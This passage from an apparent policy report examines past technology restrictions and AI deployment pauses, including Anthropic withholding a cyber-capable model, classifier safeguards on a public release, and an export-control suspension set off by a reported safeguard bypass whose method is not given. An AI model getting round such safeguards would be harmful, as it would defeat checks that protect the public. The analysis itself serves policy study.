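Voice mail, another service in Hausman's study, had fewer practical obstacles. In 1981 AT&T asked to offer it through the telephone network, but the commission refused, and a court order then barred the local telephone companies from selling it until the court lifted the ban in 1988. Companies introduced it in 1990, and about 16 million customers had it by 1996. Customers could use the telephones they already owned, but telephone companies still had to install the service, and many homes had bought answering machines in the meantime.

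### What the sudden releases had in common

The fastest changes happened when a working system already existed, users already had the equipment they needed, and one decision could remove the remaining limit.

| Case | Working system before the change? | Users already equipped? | How the limit ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Yes, in orbit | Yes | One presidential decision |
| Satellite images at 40 cm | Yes, in orbit | Yes | One licensing decision |
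| Satellite images at 31 cm | Built but not launched | Yes | The same decision, after a waiting period |
| Telehealth | Yes, phones and video services | Mostly, less so in rural areas | Emergency waivers over a few weeks |
| Drug approvals | Yes, finished drugs | Yes, through their doctors | A law, then years of hiring |
| Mobile phones | No, the networks did not exist | No | Licences issued city by city |

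The same features help to explain why idle reactors could restart without a long construction project, why genetically modified seed could spread within a few seasons, and why the cases in the table differ. In the spring of 2020, many patients needed only a telephone for a remote visit, and about a third of Medicare's remote visits early in the pandemic were by phone. But at the peak, urban doctors provided nearly four times as many remote primary care visits per Medicare patient as rural doctors did. ASPE thinks poorer rural broadband was partly responsible.

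These conditions are enough for a jump in access but not for a jump in use. People who got a better GPS signal or sharper photographs still had to find new uses for them. Telehealth is the only case here with good evidence that use rose within weeks, and a pandemic helped drive that rise.

The length of the restriction is also a poor predictor of the size of these jumps. GPS improved by the amount of error the government had been adding, no matter how long it had been adding it. Medicare patients gained access to telephone calls, an old technology. Only the satellite images and some of the drugs clearly fit the idea that developers keep improving a product while the public waits.

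The jumps may have caused so little trouble because other people had already used the same technology. Soldiers had relied on accurate GPS, government analysts had studied the sharper images, and veterans had seen their doctors by video for years. Some of the new drugs were used by patients abroad before patients in the United States. Problems could therefore be found before the wider public got access, which might not be true of a technology that nobody outside a laboratory had tried.

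## What has happened when AI models were withheld or suspended?

AI developers and governments have several times kept a working AI model from the public, usually for weeks or months. The most fully documented case is from 2026, when Anthropic withheld one model in April, released a stronger one in June, and had to disable it three days later because of a US government order. The June release was a large step up in the ability available to the public, mainly because Anthropic had made an unusually big advance before the withholding began. It did not give the public the cyberattack skills that had most worried the company.

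### Two earlier cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The full model was the same one it had described in February, so the delay held back an existing ability but did not add to it. Two recent Brown University graduates had published their own full-size copy by August, so the November release gave the public even less that was new.

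At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April, then brought it back with new privacy controls and age checks rather than a better model. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that more Italians used tools that get around blocks, starting almost immediately. In their later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers, less experienced ones briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks.

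### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version of Claude Mythos Preview might damage its internal systems before staff began using it on 24 February 2026. It had not done this with any earlier model. On 7 April, it gave the model to a limited set of partners and announced that it would not make it generally available.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because, according to its *System Card* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them with little human help. This skill could help defenders find and fix flaws or help attackers exploit them. Anthropic made the decision separately from its formal safety policy, which did not require it to withhold the model.

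The partners were organisations that maintain important software. Under the terms of the programme, Project Glasswing, they could use the model only for cyber defence. This is a form of staged access, in which a developer opens a model to one group after another instead of to everyone at once. Anthropic monitored the partners' use but did not block suspicious requests, since defenders often need to do what attackers do. It planned to block many such requests in any model it released to the public.

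The model was far better than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time. On a test called CyberGym, it reproduced 83% of the known software flaws, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. It scored 86% on questions about scientific charts without using tools, compared with 61.5%. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its training data ended, it scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3%. An outside tester also found that it was the first leading model that could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

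Anthropic released two intermediate models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, before June, so its customers got better models without waiting for Mythos Preview.

### Release, suspension and return

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 was the same trained model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

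Fable 5's main new safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on building leading AI models as the classifiers' targets. When a classifier detects one of these, an older Opus model answers instead. Customers therefore got the new model's full ability for ordinary software requests, but roughly what was already on sale for questions about cyberattacks. The release narrowed the gap between the research frontier and released capability much more in some fields than in others.

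Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both models after learning of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls required the company to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

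The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July for users worldwide on Anthropic's own services, while customers of other companies' cloud platforms had to wait for those platforms to be reconnected. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier, which mistakenly blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The public therefore had slightly less capability available for those tasks on 1 July than on 9 June.

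### How much of the June leap had Anthropic been holding back?

We can roughly estimate from Anthropic's test results how much of Fable 5's ability the company had developed by April and then withheld, and how much it added afterwards. The last column of the table shows the share of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 that Mythos Preview already had. All scores are percentages, and dashes mark tests for which Anthropic gave no separate Fable 5 score.

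| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Share already in Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Pro) | 69.2 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 77% |
| Easier software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88.6 | 93.9 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 77% |
| Expert questions, no tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 49.8 | 56.8 | – | 59.0 | 76% |
| Scientific charts, no tools (CharXiv) | 80.5 | 86.2 | – | 88.9 | 68% |
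| Medical tasks (HealthBench Professional) | 56.9 | 64.7 | – | 66.0 | 86% |
| Legal tasks (Legal Agent Benchmark, public set) | 9.6 | 13.4 | – | 16.9 | 52% |
| Hard mathematics (RiemannBench) | 34.0 | 43.0 | – | 55.0 | 43% |

Anthropic had been holding back about three-quarters of the June improvement in software engineering, but more than half of the improvement in hard mathematics came from later training. Withholding Mythos Preview stored up no capability on one set of difficult biology problems, where it scored 29.6%, below Opus 4.8's 40%. Mythos 5 scored 46.1% on the same problems.

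These shares are rough. They depend on which tests are chosen, and a point near the top of a test may be harder to earn than one in the middle. Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself. But the software results come from hundreds of problems, averaged over repeated runs, and the two sets give almost the same share.

The public also received only part of the improvement. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests programming through text commands, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88%. Fable 5's safeguards sometimes passed work to Opus 4.8, so the public received less than a third of Mythos 5's gain over Opus 4.8 on that test. In cybersecurity, the public received almost none of the gain. Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at writing attacks but only modestly better than Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

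The intermediate releases had meanwhile closed some of the gap. On the chart questions, the best score of any public Claude model rose from 73.1% in April, with Sonnet 4.6, to 80.5% with Opus 4.8. Fable 5's underlying model then added 8.4 points. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April, the public would have gained 13 points at once. On this test, withholding the strongest model while releasing weaker ones made the public's progress smoother. A deployment pause that also stopped the weaker models would not have had this effect.

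### The frontier had jumped first

Anthropic also combines many test results into a single score, using its own version of Epoch AI's index of overall ability. The best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. At face value, the later training added about 2.4 points, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The index had risen much faster just before that. Anthropic estimates that its models improved 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where it divides the record. The company interviewed the people involved and attributes the speedup to specific advances that human researchers made without much help from AI. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't check this explanation. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, which suggests that the research frontier jumped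 once and then returned to its usual pace.

The public therefore saw a large jump in capability in June because the most advanced models had already made one by April. In the rough formula for J, most of the jump came from the gap that was already there when the restriction began, as it did with GPS. Only about nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, which is too little time for much more capability to build up at an ordinary pace of research.

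At least in software engineering, customers could not have bought the withheld capability from another company. In Anthropic's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2%, both well below Opus 4.8. Rival models therefore did not make the June increase in available capability any smaller.

### What an 18-day suspension can show

The 18-day export controls are the closest thing yet to a deployment pause on a leading AI model. They show that a developer can remove a model from worldwide use almost immediately and restore it just as quickly. Unlike American nuclear companies, the developer did not have to build a factory or retrain staff.

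A partial restriction can also become a total one. The government had restricted access for foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too. To cut off only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed a way to verify nationality. A future pause with exemptions for hospitals or universities could have the same problem if developers can't quickly check who qualifies.

We can learn very little about stored capability from the suspension, because it lasted only 18 days. Even if research ran at five times its old pace, as in the last months of Gan's scenario, 18 days would store only about three months of progress. At an ordinary pace, the gain could easily be too small to detect on Anthropic's index. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, treats 1.5 points on the index as about a month of progress, so 18 days would be worth 0.9 points, while the uncertainty range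 around Mythos 5's score is eight points wide.

No such gain reached the public, because Anthropic restored the same model with a stricter classifier. A stronger version could have appeared on 1 July only if Anthropic had already finished one and chosen to release it. The suspension of the gene therapy Elevidys ended in much the same way as this one.

The episode was also too short to test the effects specific to long restrictions. Investors had little time to withdraw, and researchers had little reason to leave. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and its users could go back to Opus 4.8 or use a competitor's model. A two-year pause covering every developer would remove those alternatives and much of the industry's income. The episode was too brief to show whether a suspension also frees computing power for research.

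We also can't infer from demand in July how quickly people would take up a model after a long pause, since that demand may have reflected curiosity, interrupted projects or Anthropic's terms. Anthropic included Fable 5 in several subscriptions for only the first week, up to half of a customer's usage limit, and then charged for it separately. In August, thezvi referred to a relatively low rate of adoption for Fable 5. If that is right, the capability of released models jumped much more than people's use of it.

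### The model Anthropic did not plan to release

Six weeks after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic disclosed that it had a better, unreleased system, which it called "Model 2". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the disclosure came on 14 August, in a 186-page report on the risks of Anthropic's models.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better for many internal jobs, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and tests but never intends to release.

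The size of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. It scored 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's index, which thezvi estimates is worth about a month of progress. thezvi suspects that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not train it in a broad range of other skills. The lead looks much larger on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. But a difference of several points on that test may not mean much, since Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview.

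Anthropic has trouble measuring the difference too. It said in its report that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Without a way to measure the gap between its internal and public models, a company can't tell outsiders how large a jump to expect.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. A developer needs to try many versions, and one that works well for its own engineers may be too expensive, narrow or unreliable to sell. thezvi suggests that Anthropic may also have considered Model 2 too dangerous or worried about helping other developers advance. These motives could all have played a part. But if the model was only ever an internal tool, it wasn't a finished product, and changing the law wouldn't have led to its release.

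*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* recognizes that a company may use a model internally before offering it to the public, or may only ever use it internally. A model adds directly to the jump at the end of a pause only if the company would release it if allowed. In the formula for J, models like Model 2 lower r, the share of the stored progress that comes out at once. They can still affect the jump indirectly if developers use them to build better models for sale.

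Anthropic's public models also improved. It has since released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it described as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. It is unclear whether Anthropic used Model 2 to help build them. Anthropic never released Model 2, but Model 2's lead over the models available to outsiders would have shrunk when the new ones appeared.

### Are OpenAI and Google holding back stronger models?

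Axios reported that when Anthropic disclosed Model 2, OpenAI was also slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name. Astra was closer to stored capability than Model 2 was, because OpenAI intended it for customers from the start.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an AI model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. OpenAI said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Google gave its gold-level model to a small group of mathematicians and, within two weeks of its announcement, sold subscribers a faster version that reached only the bronze standard. These announcements are evidence of a gap between the companies' internal and public models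 in one difficult skill, but not of how far ahead the internal models were overall.

Google has also described using AI internally before announcing it. It introduced AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves computer programs, in May 2025. By then, Google's data centres had been using a scheduling rule found by the system for more than a year. The delay in announcing a system can therefore be much longer than the usual delay in selling one.

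Some of this gap is routine. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use (2026)* says leading companies use their most advanced models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible public release. Safety tests and further improvements take up some of that time. The report also counts a publicly available model as internal if staff have a version with fewer safety filters or greater abilities. By that definition, the model underlying Fable 5 still counted as internal after Fable 5's release, because Anthropic's staff could also use Mythos 5.

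Estimates from outside the companies are less precise. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* puts insiders about two months ahead of outsiders. This figure is the author's judgement and is similar to the median answer from company staff the author asked informally. It measures what insiders know, which is different from what their models can do. An employee may know that a training run is going well before anyone can use the result, while outsiders may learn of a model like Mythos Preview on the day partners get it and still have no access.

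Redwood Research gives two reasons to doubt that insiders know much more than outsiders: ChatGPT's success surprised even people who had worked on it, and downloadable models are not far behind closed ones. The second reason fits the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured.

The leads in the 2026 cases fall in a similar range. Staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5. Model 2's lead was about one month by Anthropic's index, but possibly much more for research. These figures suggest that, without a pause, a company's internal models usually lead its public ones by months rather than years. However, the evidence relies heavily on Anthropic, and a company with a much larger lead might have strong commercial reasons to hide it.

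Redwood Research notes that if AI research speeds up, models will improve more in the same two months. The public could then get a bigger improvement with each release, even if a company kept its usual schedule of safety tests.

Better disclosure would reduce some of this uncertainty. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report on their internal models' capabilities, how they use the models, what protects against harm, and who makes decisions about them. They also discuss the risks of disclosure and how developers could reduce them. The most useful facts for judging stored capability would be when a model became useful internally, how it compares with the best public one, and whether the company plans to release it. Anthropic's August report at least partly covered the last two.

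### A new stage before release

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order that added a possible step before a model's public release. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the order's text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May, so developers had some warning.

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, whom developers and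 officials would choose together. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August.

The order also barred using this section to require a licence for developing or releasing AI models. But *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the order set up a substantial government process for testing models before release. This was the administration's first direct involvement in such testing. Developers might find it hard to refuse a voluntary review by a government that is also their customer and regulator.

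Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a separate power, export controls, to stop a model that was already on sale. A developer could therefore follow a voluntary process and still lose permission to serve many of its customers. That gave developers a reason to involve the government earlier, since fixing a problem before release disrupts fewer people than suspending a product already in use.

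When the suspension ended, Anthropic committed to giving chosen government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would assign staff to help test them before a broad release. It also committed to quickly reporting significant ways to bypass its safeguards and to providing computing power for joint research. Some of this continued almost two years of earlier work with the government, so the commitments mostly expanded an existing practice.

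Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of newly found ways past a model's safeguards. Under the draft, the rating depends on how much ability the method gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Governments had no agreed standard for when such a discovery justified action. A shared scale could make suspensions rarer, or at least easier to predict, but only if officials accepted it.

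Whether government access lengthens the public's wait depends on when officials get the model. Mythos Preview spent six weeks in internal use and another nine with partners before the public got a comparable model, a total of 15 weeks. If officials had done their 30 days of testing during the six internal weeks, the public would have waited no longer. If they had started only after Anthropic finished its own tests, the wait could have grown to about 19 weeks.

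The order also put no limit on how long trusted partners could have a model before everyone else. For Mythos Preview, that stage lasted more than twice as long as the maximum government review. It gave some outsiders practice with a model the public couldn't use. Whether such practice makes the eventual jump less abrupt depends on what partners learn and how widely they can apply it. For everyone else, a longer partner stage means a larger gap at release unless the developer keeps offering weaker models in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

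## Would AI research keep its pace during a deployment pause?

AI laboratories could probably continue research at about its present pace for the first year of a deployment pause. They have money, they could use the computing power that now serves customers, and their own models already do much of the research work. The effect of a longer pause is harder to predict, because the laboratories would run short of money while their models might keep getting better at research. Most of the public debate about pausing AI, however, has been about pausing training, and its central issue is computer chips.

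### Would a training pause end in a leap?

In a 2023 debate about whether to pause AI, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett warned that a pause could lead to a leap in capability. Belrose argued that most proposals would have stopped developers from training larger models but left chipmakers free to improve their products, since so many other industries buy chips. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use all that computing power immediately, and capability would leap. Belrose also doubted that governments would manage to end the pause gradually, because countries outside it would be catching up and pressure to lift it would grow.

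Barnett agrees that capability could jump almost overnight and expects a longer pause to produce a bigger jump. Algorithms would also keep improving during the pause. Barnett cites an estimate that, in computer vision, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months. Much of that progress comes from small experiments, which a cap on large training runs would not restrict.

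But Barnett thinks governments might keep extending the pause, or lift it very slowly, if everyone could see the jump coming. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett put the chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%. A pause that never ended would not lead to a jump, so this worry and Belrose's can't both come true of the same pause.

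A commenter on the essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calculated that after a three-year pause, the same developer could do a training run 32,000 times as large. Better chips account for a factor of 64, better algorithms for another 64, and bigger budgets for a factor of eight. The chip figure assumes a fourfold improvement every year, which the commenter took from a single generation of graphics cards. Belrose's rate gives a factor of only 2.3 for chips over three years, and the computer-vision estimate gives 16 for algorithms. With those figures and the same factor of eight for budgets, the total falls to about 300.

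The commenter thought that spending on the largest runs had been tripling every year. At that rate, three ordinary years would have brought a factor of about 1,000, so a 300-fold increase is roughly two and a half years of normal growth arriving together. That would be a large step, but it would bring spending close to the old trend without exceeding it.

The essay, written in August 2023, argues that developers wouldn't fully catch up after a pause. They need chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, such as tools for managing huge training runs and enough skilled people in one place. A pause would reduce demand for all of these. Some of the work also has to happen in sequence, so it might take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one.

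Critics replied that video games and running existing models would keep demand for chips high, and that chipmakers commit their research money years ahead. One critic thought a cap on the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem, because everything else would continue. The critics seem to be right about chips for a pause of two or three years, but it is hard to believe that chipmakers would invest for ten years as if their biggest customers were still growing.

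Neither side could say how much capability the extra computing power would add. In AI Impacts' discussion of overhang, Stein-Perlman describes two extremes and places the truth somewhere between them. At one extreme, a laboratory can efficiently turn money into computing power and computing power into capability. At the other, a training run much larger than any before it gains almost nothing from the extra size.

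The overhang argument has also been used to justify building AI faster. The If Anyone Builds It page *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used it this way in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which adds to any overhang. The page also says that the machines used to train a model can run many copies of it once training ends, which applies with or without a pause.

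### What changes when only release stops

Developers would keep training models during a deployment pause, so finished models would build up. Companies would either leave the chips they had bought to serve customers idle or use them for research, and could return them to serving customers on the day the pause ended.

Laboratories would still learn from each new run during a deployment pause, so Stein-Perlman's objection to full catch-up does not apply. The dispute about catch-up is instead over the value of s in the rough formula for J, where s is the pace of research during the pause as a share of the pace before it.

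Stein-Perlman lists several ways AI progress leads to further progress. Better models bring in revenue, attract investment and talent, generate useful data and speed up research directly. Only the direct speedup to research works without customers or the prospect of them. Progress can also slow itself, because frightening abilities can lead governments or companies to hold back. A deployment pause might weaken this effect too, because the public would see less of what the newest models can do.

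### How long would the money last?

A deployment pause would most obviously take away AI companies' sales and the growth that investors have been paying for. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 that Todd covers, it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold.

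Some companies have large reserves. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). If a company with that much cash and no sales spent a hypothetical $40 billion a year, the money would last about 19 months. If its costs tripled in the second year because it kept expanding its computing power at the industry's recent rate, the money would last less than 15 months.

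After that, it would need new investors. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will increase spending on computing power in steps, paying for one expansion and seeing what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. A deployment pause would prevent them from seeing those earnings. Investors might still pay for research if they trusted the date on which sales would resume, but in an open-ended pause they would have to spend tens of billions of dollars without knowing when, or whether, they could earn it back.

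Anthropic has been through a small version of this. In February 2026, after it refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, the US government told federal agencies to stop using its technology and named it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said the restriction would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Investors gave it the $65 billion three months later. They evidently tolerated the loss of one group of customers, though the rest of Anthropic's market was growing very fast.

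A deployment pause would hurt companies with other income least. Google could pay for AI research from advertising for years, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on selling models. Total research might therefore continue at nearly its old pace but move to fewer companies.

### Users, faults, recruits and rivals

Customers also show developers what to fix by giving models tasks the developers never thought of and making corrections that can become training data. Laboratories could get some of this feedback from their own staff, who already use unreleased models heavily for coding. But engineers would be poor substitutes for nurses or accountants, so models might improve faster at programming than at other work.

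Outsiders also find faults. The bypass that led to the suspension of Fable 5 became known within three days of the model's release. Without public use, developers would receive fewer such reports, and their safeguards would probably improve more slowly than their models. This would do little to slow frontier research, but it could reduce r, the share of stored progress that comes out at once, if companies needed extra months to repair the safeguards before selling their models.

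Recruitment would probably stay steady for a time. One critic in the overhang debate thought that many people would avoid the field only if a pause lasted at least five years and people everywhere expected it to continue. That seems about right for students choosing a subject. Experienced researchers can leave much sooner, and they stay partly because they own shares in companies whose value depends on future sales.

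Competition could speed up or slow down research during a deployment pause. A laboratory that cannot sell a new model has less reason to finish it quickly, but a firm end date would give every laboratory a reason to have its best model ready by then. Leaders would also keep more of their advantage than under a training cap, which stops them at a limit while others catch up. Rivals could no longer study a leader's newest model or train on its answers, because it would not be public.

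### Computing power that customers now use

AI companies are short of chips. In April 2026 the lead of Google's AI Studio, a service for developers, guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day, according to PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated says Google AI Studio lead*. Even at 1% a day, the gap would be 38 times as large after a year, so the guess can only describe a short period. Still, it suggests that laboratories would use any computing power freed by a pause.

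Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, quotes a simple rule from Ryan Greenblatt for how much this might help:

research speed-up = (speed-up in labour)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

Suppose a company uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research. If it switched the customer-serving chips to research, its research computing power would double, and research would run about 37% faster.

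The gain from freed computing power comes only once. Kwa puts the ordinary growth of computing power at threefold a year, so a doubling equals less than eight months of growth. If lost revenue made a company stop buying chips when the pause began, it would at first have more computing power for research than it would have had without the pause, but less before the first year was over.

### How much do AI models speed up AI research?

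The best measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind that conclusion. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration,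 or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of the advances behind Mythos Preview.

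Outsiders cannot verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research, while the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

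The speed-up is hard to see from outside the laboratories. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone fit a single step up at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The faster trend shows up clearly only when unreleased models are included. During a deployment pause, nobody outside the laboratories would see any new models, so governments could badly misjudge how much capability was building up.

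Other evidence points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 80% of it. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed four times the output. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the gain. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool, and used AI judges to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. By that estimate, the contributors finished more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. These estimates are an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

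Surveys and experiments have struggled to measure how much AI helps people work. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents estimated AI had doubled the value of their work, but METR's own staff, who know how often people overestimate such gains, gave the lowest estimates. A controlled trial would be more reliable, but METR (2026) reported in February that its latest one no longer gave a trustworthy figure, partly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

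Kwa explains why producing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than eight times. In a standard economic model, if researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding and now produce M times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of M^β. With β at one half and M at eight, that is about 2.8, which Kwa lowers to about 2.5 to allow for wordier and less useful code. By Greenblatt's rule, a labour speed-up of 2.8 makes research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast, because research also depends on computing power.

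In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's doubling to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Better algorithms are only one source of capability, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. That improvement depends on experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally, the speedup in researchers' work must be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is roughly ten times.

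Part of the gap between 2.5 and ten arises because Kwa used data from the spring and counted only the effect of coding tools. The rest comes from different assumptions about how much limited computing power and diminishing returns hold researchers back. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track measures such as how researchers divide their time, which would narrow the range. The effect of a pause depends more on the overall pace of research than on the speed of individual researchers, and METR's estimate of that pace is the most direct.

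### Why a doubled pace does not make s equal to two

If a pause began now, the research pace just before it would already include most of the speed-up that METR measured. Continuing to use the same AI tools would therefore only keep s near one. For s to reach two, research would have to double in speed again.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI research from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Cotra argues that faster research produces better models, which speed up research further. But as Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, people could not review it quickly enough. Claude is also less impressive at deciding what to do next. At 129 moments Anthropic selected where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen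 well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

A shortage of chips could matter more. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a model in which even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could speed up AI software progress at most about 30 times if computing power stayed fixed. That ceiling is far above two, so it doesn't rule out another doubling. But each gain in labour would speed up progress less than the one before, at a time when a company without revenue might have stopped buying chips.

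The wording of the pause could matter as much as any of this. If the pace of research has doubled and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the increase, research without that assistance would run at about 1.2 times the old pace. A pause on sales alone would leave the speed-up from AI in place, but one that also stopped developers from using new and existing models for their own research would cut s to about 0.6.

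### One company, one country or everyone

If one company stopped releasing models, its customers would move to its rivals. When it resumed, publicly available capability would jump only by the company's lead over those rivals, which might be a few months. The company would also have lost revenue and probably staff. Anthropic concedes that a pause by one company would mainly change which company was ahead.

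The effect of a national pause depends on what it forbids. If American developers could not sell at home but could sell abroad, they would keep much of their revenue, as American seed companies did while Europe approved no new genetically modified crops. Americans would then miss out on several years of models that people in other countries were using.

If American companies could not release models anywhere, foreign models would replace theirs. The best downloadable models are Chinese and lag the leading closed models by months. A government can't easily recall a model that people have copied onto their own machines. If research kept its pace in both countries, a two-year American pause would store up only about four months of progress, the existing American lead. Two other versions of this scenario show how much the result depends on Chinese rivals. In both, Chinese models start four months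 behind and Americans can use them throughout.

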